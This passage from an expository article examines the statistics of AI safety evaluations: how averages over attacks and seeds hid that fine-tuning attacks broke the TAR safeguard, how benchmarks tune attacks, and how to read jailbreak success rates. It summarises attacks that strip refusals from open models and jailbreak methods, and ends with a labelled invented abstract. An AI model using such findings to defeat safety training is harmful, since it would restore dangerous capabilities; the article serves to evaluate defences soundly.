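Tamirisa and colleagues originally tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported the mean. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data, with different settings. The original results had already shown that one method largely broke the safeguard. Only two of the 28 attacks used that method, so they had a fourteenth of the weight in the average, although an attacker would choose one of those two.

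A revised version of the TAR paper cites this criticism and narrows its claim. It describes resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, where the original claimed up to 5,000, and acknowledges that robustness varies with the fine-tuning method. It still reports results as averages. Across 26 attacks with several seeds each, TAR's mean accuracy on the biology test is 35.2% after the attack, compared with 70.5% for the model without a safeguard and 28.1% for TAR before any attack.

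That 35.2% could mean that about four of the 26 attacks restored the model completely and the other 22 achieved nothing, or that every attack recovered 7 points, which would be an impressive defence. The first is closer, because the paper's chart of individual attacks shows accuracy near guessing for most of them and much higher for a few.

Averaging over seeds can hide a successful attack in the same way. If two of three runs leave the model at 28.1% and the third restores it to 70.5%, the reported mean is 42.2%, which looks like a partial recovery that no run produced. Reporting the highest result alongside the mean would solve this. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case over seeds, because "defenders can not control the random seeds used by attackers in practice."

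### Harmless fine-tuning and unstable safety scores

Seeds also matter in fine-tuning that isn't meant as an attack. Developers often fine-tune an open model on ordinary data to adapt it to a task, and this can accidentally weaken its refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how consistent this effect is. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and gave every model 440 harmful requests.

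Harmfulness, the share of requests that the model fulfilled, rose substantially above the original model's in every case, but the size of the rise varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the same training gave a score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Some of that gap may come from randomness in the responses. With 440 requests, that randomness could give a single score a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so five scores would typically span less than 5 points even if the models were identical. The 9-point gap is also the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues examined. But scores still varied between seeds when the models always produced their most likely next word, so training accounts for part of the spread.

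A study that fine-tunes once can show that safety got worse, but it can't rank two protective methods that differ by a few points. Fraser and colleagues found that sampling at a higher temperature raised the average harmfulness of one of the two models they tested. But the ranges across fine-tuning seeds overlapped so much that someone with a single fine-tuned model could have concluded that a higher temperature lowered harmfulness.

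The choice of test can matter more than the seed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems looked much safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another, a disagreement that more seeds would not have resolved.

### How two 2026 benchmarks handle seeds and tuning

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address poorly tuned attacks by searching for good settings automatically. For most combinations of model and attack, they run 40 trials with different settings. They discard trials in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. They then report the most harmful of the remaining trials. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the strongest attack reached at least 0.74 on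 all 21 models, including five with published safeguards. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model.

This is much closer to what a real attacker would do than a single run with fixed settings. However, the benchmark does not repeat the same settings with several seeds, so its results do not separate the effect of tuning from luck. If 40 equally good settings gave scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 6.5 points above their average by chance.

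An attacker can keep and use the weights from a lucky training run, so the part of the bonus that comes from lucky training is real. A retest on fresh responses would remove any part that comes from luck in the sampled responses or the grading, as it does for selected jailbreak prompts.

Hossain and colleagues also report an average over the malicious attacks, partly to reflect how much searching an attacker might need. The average is a weak indicator of this because each figure in it is already the best of up to 40 trials. The share of trials that produced a harmful and capable model would indicate this more directly.

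*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures how long a safeguard lasts during an attack. It tests the model every 100 steps, multiplies the model's safety score by its general capability, and combines the products into one number. A model that stays safe for 400 steps gets more credit than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. Multiplying by capability also prevents a safeguard from scoring well by ruining the model, which is why TAR came last of the 11 models.

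Their ranking gives one number per model, without a range over seeds, and each test uses only 100 questions. The best safeguarded model scored 0.321, and the unprotected model they compared it with scored 0.316. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the unprotected model was also a slightly different version of Llama.

### What is a higher average cost worth?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop every run to be useful. If each run takes compute $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, one success takes $c/p$ on average. A safeguard can increase this by making each run longer, which Dahlgren and Muhamed measure, or by making success rarer, which can be measured by rerunning the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers won't use a significant fraction of the compute it took to pretrain the model, since they could then train their own without a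 safeguard. Qi and colleagues accept that increasing the average compute needed may have some value, though they don't count it as security against the worst case.

They compare the problem to rating safes. One common rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, and nobody thinks this makes the safe unbreakable. A safeguard could carry a similar rating if the attacker's budget covers all attempts together. A claim to resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning should then also cover five separate runs of 1,000 steps.

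By that standard, the increase in compute has to be very large to matter. Qi and colleagues estimate that one run of the original attacks on TAR takes at most about $9\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Pretraining a model of that size (8 billion parameters) on about 15 trillion tokens of text takes roughly $7\times10^{23}$ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. An attacker could therefore make about 8,000 attempts with 1% of the compute needed for pretraining. A safeguard that lets one run in five succeed multiplies the attacker's compute by five on average, which is negligible compared with pretraining.

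Repeating an attack takes skill and persistence as well as compute. An inexperienced attacker may give up after one failed run, or not know how to fix an unstable one. But once one attacker succeeds, they can publish the altered weights for everyone else to use.

The case for reporting averages is strongest when the threat is an accident. A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data usually does it once and doesn't select the most harmful version, so typical behaviour matters most. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a safeguard called CRL had an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model, but both scored 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. CRL may therefore protect against careless developers even though it does nothing against determined attackers. The 0.26 and 0.35 figures exaggerate the accidental risk, because the benchmark picks the most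 harmful of 40 trials even for harmless fine-tuning.

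## How should a reader judge a reported success rate?

A success rate can be strong evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another. Papers on attacks and defences mostly claim that a particular model can be broken, that one attack beats another, or that a training method yields robust models. Each claim generalises over something different, and the experiment has to include repeated runs that vary it.

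| Claim | What to repeat | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| This model can be broken | The attack, on this one model | The best result, with the budget that produced it |
| This attack beats that one | Both attacks, on the same test cases with equal budgets | The mean difference and its uncertainty |
| This training method yields robust models | The training, from new seeds | The mean over trained models, the spread and the worst model |

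Chouldechova and colleagues call a result showing that an attack can break a model an "existence proof". One harmful response that other people can reproduce is enough, and more training seeds would add nothing. The opposite claim, that an attack cannot break the model, depends on the number of restarts. A claim that one attack beats another on models in general, rather than on one model, needs tests on several victim models, because one of the attacks may happen to suit the model tested.

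A ± sign alone doesn't show what the researchers repeated. *SALSA* (2026) describes an attack in which a trained generator writes text to add to harmful requests. The attack's success rate on Llama-2-13b-chat was 98.6% ± 1.1 points over five seeds. The paper makes clear that all five runs used the same generator, so the 1.1 points measure only the variation from sampling the added text. The result is good evidence that this generator breaks this model reliably, but it provides no evidence about a generator trained again from scratch.

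### Trained models and attack runs

Suppose a researcher trains $m$ models from different seeds and attacks each one $r$ times. The result of attack run $j$ on model $i$ is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+T_i+A_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average result for the training method. $T_i$ is the luck of training model $i$, with standard deviation $s_T$, and $A_{ij}$ is the luck of one attack run, with standard deviation $s_A$. The average of all the results contains $m$ independent values of $T$ and $mr$ independent values of $A$, so its variance is

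$$\frac{s_T^2}{m}+\frac{s_A^2}{mr}.$$

As with repeated retraining in a poisoning experiment, more attack runs shrink only the second term. With $s_T=2$ and $s_A=1$ percentage points, the standard errors are:

| Trained models | Attack runs per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.05 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.00 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 point |
| 5 | 5 | 0.92 points |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 points |

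A researcher who attacks one model five times will also underestimate the error. The five results have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the researcher would calculate a standard error of $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45 points. But as an estimate for the training method, the average has a standard error of 2.05 points, more than four times as large.

The rule for dividing compute between poisoning targets and retrainings also applies to dividing it between attack runs and trained models. In the example, if training a model takes 16 times as much compute as an attack run, the rule gives two attack runs per model.

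The same problem arises with any random choice that all the runs share. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured it on five ordinary machine-learning tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They tuned the training settings once, kept the data split fixed and varied only the initial weights. Even on the task where this worked best, averaging up to 100 trainings was only as precise as averaging two that had each been tuned separately on a new split. When they also varied the data split, the data order and the other random choices, the same number of trainings gave an average as precise as that of 2 to 100 separately tuned trainings, depending on the task.

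A robustness paper that tunes its method once and then reports results from five seeds probably understates its error too. It is hard to know by how much, because Bouthillier and colleagues measured ordinary performance instead of robustness.

### The limit set by the test cases

The choice of test cases adds a third error. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of 50 harmful requests, and always on the same 25. For a claim about harmful requests in general, the standard error is

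$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}=7.1\ \text{points},$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. More seeds can't reduce it, because every seed gives the same 25 successes. The margin is 7 points with 200 requests and 3 points with 1,000. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports margins of 5.5 to 6.9 points for its results on 200 cases, in line with this formula.

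If some requests succeed with one seed and fail with another, averaging over seeds removes part of the error. The full variance is then

$$\frac{s_T^2}{m}+\frac{s_A^2}{mr}+\frac{s_C^2}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of test cases and $s_C$ is the standard deviation of their average success rates. (Changes in the outcome of a single case from run to run already count towards $s_T$ and $s_A$.) Between two runs on the same model, the phi coefficient equals the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attacks on Vicuna had a phi of 0.62. With that agreement and a 50% success rate, even an unlimited number of attack seeds would lower the 14-point margin only to 11.

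Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Repeated sampling can then remove at most two thirds of the variance, which would lower the margin to 8 points. Miller also warns against setting the model's temperature to zero to reduce noise. In the same example, doing so turns every probability into 0 or 1 and triples the variance that repetition cannot remove.

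The error bar should include the third term, the error from the choice of requests, if the claim is about harmful requests in general, but not if the claim is only that a model complied with 25 of these 50 requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, similarly separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

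The error from having a limited number of test cases can easily be larger than the error from seeds. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) compares its attack with a random baseline that succeeded 9.4% of the time. The 95% interval due to the number of test cases ran from 4.4% to 17.4%, while the baseline's standard deviation over ten seeds was at most 2.6 percentage points.

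Test cases should also count separately only if they are independent. When questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence, as Miller found on a reading test with several questions per passage. Jailbreak tests have the same structure when they include several paraphrases of one request, or when researchers pool results over seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their intervals as if 1,000 prompts run with five seeds were 5,000 independent trials. At a 50% success rate, this gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points, but if each prompt gives the same result with every seed, the correct margin is 3.1.

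*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

For small test sets, the usual "± 1.96 standard errors" is itself unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it usually gives intervals that are far too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. The worst example is an attack that fails on all 50 requests, for which the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Monteuuis and colleagues use, runs from 0% to 7.1% in that case. For a success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent cases, with $z=1.96$, its ends are

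$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

### Two attacks on the same cases

Much of the test-case error cancels when two attacks are tested on the same requests. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and attack B on 50. Many patterns of success and failure would give these totals, including the following two.

| | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail |
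|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar attacks | 15 | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Unrelated attacks | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Only requests on which the attacks disagree help show which is better. If the attacks were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any disagreement. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then occur 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur 20% of the time. The same 10-point lead is therefore fairly good evidence in the first case and weak evidence in the second. Readers can tell which case applies only if the paper publishes its results for each request.

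Miller gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect a true difference $d$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% false-positive rate:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{v}{d^2}.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two attacks' outcomes on one request. If both attacks succeed about half the time and agree as closely as Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs, $v$ is 0.19, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 600 requests. The number needed is likely to be higher, because two different attacks would probably agree less than two runs of one attack. Many of the jailbreak studies described above used 50 or 100 requests.

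Sampling more responses per request helps when new requests are hard to find. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A paired test of this kind accounts for luck that affects each request separately, but not for luck that shifts many requests at once, such as a training seed that makes the whole model weaker. A comparison of training methods therefore has to treat each trained model as one observation.

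### How many models to train

If each method has $m$ trained models and single results have standard deviation $s$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference $d$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $d=2.8\,s\sqrt{2/m}$ and solving for $m$ gives

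$$m\approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}.$$

| Standard deviation of one result | True difference | Models per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 points | 1 point | 3 |
| 0.39 points | 0.5 points | 10 |
| 2 points | 4 points | 4 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 16 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 63 |

The 0.39-point figure comes from the ten large adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier. With the 11.8-point spread that Le and Cao measured in one setting, confirming a gain of 8.5 points would take 31 models per method. Confirming a difference half as large takes four times as many models.

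The formula is slightly optimistic because it treats $s$ as known. When the researcher has to estimate $s$ from the same few models, the 16 in the table becomes 17 and the 4 becomes 6.

Pairing can reduce the number of trainings needed to compare two methods. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend using the same data split and the same seed for both methods in each pair of trainings. If the paired results have correlation $\rho$, the required number is multiplied by $1-\rho$. A shared data split may help a lot, but Bouthillier and colleagues expect little benefit from sharing the seed for the initial weights when the networks have different designs.

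They also propose comparing two methods by the probability that one training of the first beats one training of the second. They accept an improvement if the 95% interval for this probability lies above 0.5 and extends beyond 0.75. The rule needs 29 trainings per method to be reliable. For normally distributed results, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations, and the formula above gives 18 trainings per method for that difference. Their number is higher mainly because they want a 95% chance of detecting a real improvement, while the formula uses 80%.

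In their simulations, this rule gave a false positive about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing single runs, with the size of a typical published gain as the threshold, gave a false positive about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements.

### Intervals for three or five seeds

With few seeds, the estimate of the spread is itself uncertain, and the interval has to be wider to allow for that. The standard choice is the $t$-interval:

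$$\bar y\pm t_{0.975,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

The multiplier $t$ is 4.30 for three models, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The margin is therefore about $2.5s$ with three models, $1.2s$ with five and $0.7s$ with ten. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports such intervals for a defence trained with four seeds.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) shows how much the choice of interval matters. The paper tests an attack that disturbs a language model's internal activations. By one of the paper's measures, the attack succeeded 42%, 56% and 65% of the time with three seeds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mean is 54% and the standard deviation is 12 points. Taking the usual 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean gives an interval from 41% to 67%, while the $t$-interval runs from 26% to 83%. The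 paper calls the variation not substantial and takes all its main results from the first seed. That seed gave the lowest of the three rates here and the highest on another model.

A result from a seed fixed in advance is repeatable but may not be typical. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and results vary greatly between runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games and examined what researchers would have concluded from fewer runs. Comparing median scores from three to ten runs, as is common, could easily rank the algorithms incorrectly.

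Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs. Intervals made by resampling each game's runs separately and combining the games worked well with ten runs but were too narrow with three. For a single success rate measured with three seeds, only ten different bootstrap samples are possible, and their averages all fall within the range of the three results. In an example with highly variable results, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that bootstrap intervals needed about 20 runs to be accurate.

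Their other recommendation, the interquartile mean, suits robustness less well. It discards the top and bottom quarter of the results and averages the rest, which prevents a few extreme runs from dominating. But if one training run in four collapses, as can happen with single-step adversarial training, the interquartile mean may leave out the failures a developer needs to know about.

The $t$-interval also works badly when some training runs collapse, because it assumes roughly normal results. A paper with few seeds should list every result. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the range of six independent results has a 97% chance of containing the true median, and the range of three has a 75% chance.

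### The best of several seeds

Some papers train several models and report only the best. If the results are normally distributed, the best of $k$ is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for $k=3$, 1.16 for $k=5$ and 1.54 for $k=10$. With a standard deviation of 2 points, reporting the best of five adds about 2.3 points on average, which is more than many published improvements.

If both methods get five seeds and have the same spread, the bias cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel if the new method gets five seeds and the old one gets one, or if one method's results vary more than the other's. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem with two algorithms they compared, CURL and DER. The published CURL score used a maximum and the DER score did not, which made CURL look better. When they scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

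A developer who plans to release only one model has a good reason to pick the best, and part of that model's advantage is real. In the example with $s_T=2$ and $s_A=1$, single results have a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and the best of five scores 2.6 points above average. Training differences account for four fifths of the variance, so about 2.1 of the 2.6 points should remain when someone attacks the model again, and the other 0.5 came from luck in the attack. The chosen model may also have been lucky in the test cases, so the developer should test it on new cases and report that result.

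Taking the best result over restarts on each input has no such bias, because a single success settles whether that input is vulnerable.

### When only one training run is affordable

One trained model is enough for claims about that model. Bouthillier and colleagues note that when someone else supplies a finished model, the test data are the only remaining source of variation. Attacks add their own randomness, but repeating an attack takes much less compute than training a model. When training takes too much compute to repeat, researchers can attack one model thoroughly, use many test cases and limit their conclusion to that model.

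To make a cautious claim about the training method, the researchers can take an estimate of $s$ from earlier work or from several smaller models. Two single runs of equally good methods will differ by more than $2.8s$ only 5% of the time. This threshold is 1.1 points for $s=0.39$ and 5.5 points for $s=2$. If the older method takes less compute and the researchers can train it five times, the threshold falls to about $2.1s$.

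An estimate of the variation between seeds may be wrong if it is borrowed from an older method, especially if the new method sometimes collapses and the old one doesn't. Training smaller models several times could reveal this, though a large model may behave differently. Saved copies from different points of one training run are a poor substitute for new seeds, since they share the same initial weights and early training.

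### A checklist for one abstract

There is still little official guidance on these questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results. When NIST requested comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge."

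For jailbreaks, Monteuuis and colleagues want papers to report the grader's temperature, the number of harmful verdicts required for success, and confidence intervals. They consider the attack seed unimportant for ranking attacks, but recommend averaging over at least three seeds when the success rate itself matters. Their evidence on seeds comes from only ten prompts, so the claim about ranking is weakly supported. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the statistical calculations for paired and grouped test cases, using decades-old methods.

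A reader can get a long way with six questions:

1. Which of the three claims does the paper make?
2. Did the researchers repeat what that claim generalises over?
3. How many independent test cases did they use?
4. Did both sides get the same cases, budget and grader?
5. Is the reported figure an average or the best of several?
6. Is the difference larger than the combined error?

Here is an invented abstract for a made-up defence called Tortoise:

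> We introduce Tortoise, a fine-tuning method that makes language models robust to jailbreaks. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 38%. Results are averages over five attack seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 point. We test 50 harmful requests and count a request as broken if any of 20 responses is harmful. Tortoise also beats the best earlier defence, whose developers report 41%. We trained five models with different seeds and report the most robust one.

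The first line makes a claim about a training method, so the evidence should be an average over several fine-tuned models.

The second line gives a result for one model. If the 12-point drop is larger than the error, it could show that this model became safer.

The 1 point in the third line measures only the variation caused by the attack's randomness. It implies a standard error of 0.45 points for the average on this model and these requests, but does not measure how another fine-tuned model would do.

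In the fourth line, the 12-point difference comes down to six requests, 25 against 19. If Tortoise fixed six requests and made none worse, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 3% of the time. If it fixed ten and made four worse, the chance would be 18%. Readers can't tell from the abstract which case is closer to the truth. Both rates may also be too high, because a request counts as a success if any of its 20 responses is graded as one, which gives the grader 20 chances to report a false success.

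The 3-point lead in the fifth line amounts to 1.5 requests out of 50. The earlier developers may also have used different requests, graders and budgets. Even under identical conditions, confirming a 3-point difference with $s=2$ would take about seven models per method.

The last line weakens the comparison further. With $s=2$, choosing the best of five models would lower the reported success rate by about 2.3 points, so a typical Tortoise model would score about 40%, less than a point better than the earlier defence. The researchers already have the other four models, so they could report all five without new training. Until they do, the abstract supports only a narrower statement: "The most robust of five models fine-tuned with Tortoise gave a harmful response to about 19 of 50 requests within 20 attempts, compared with about 25 for the original model."
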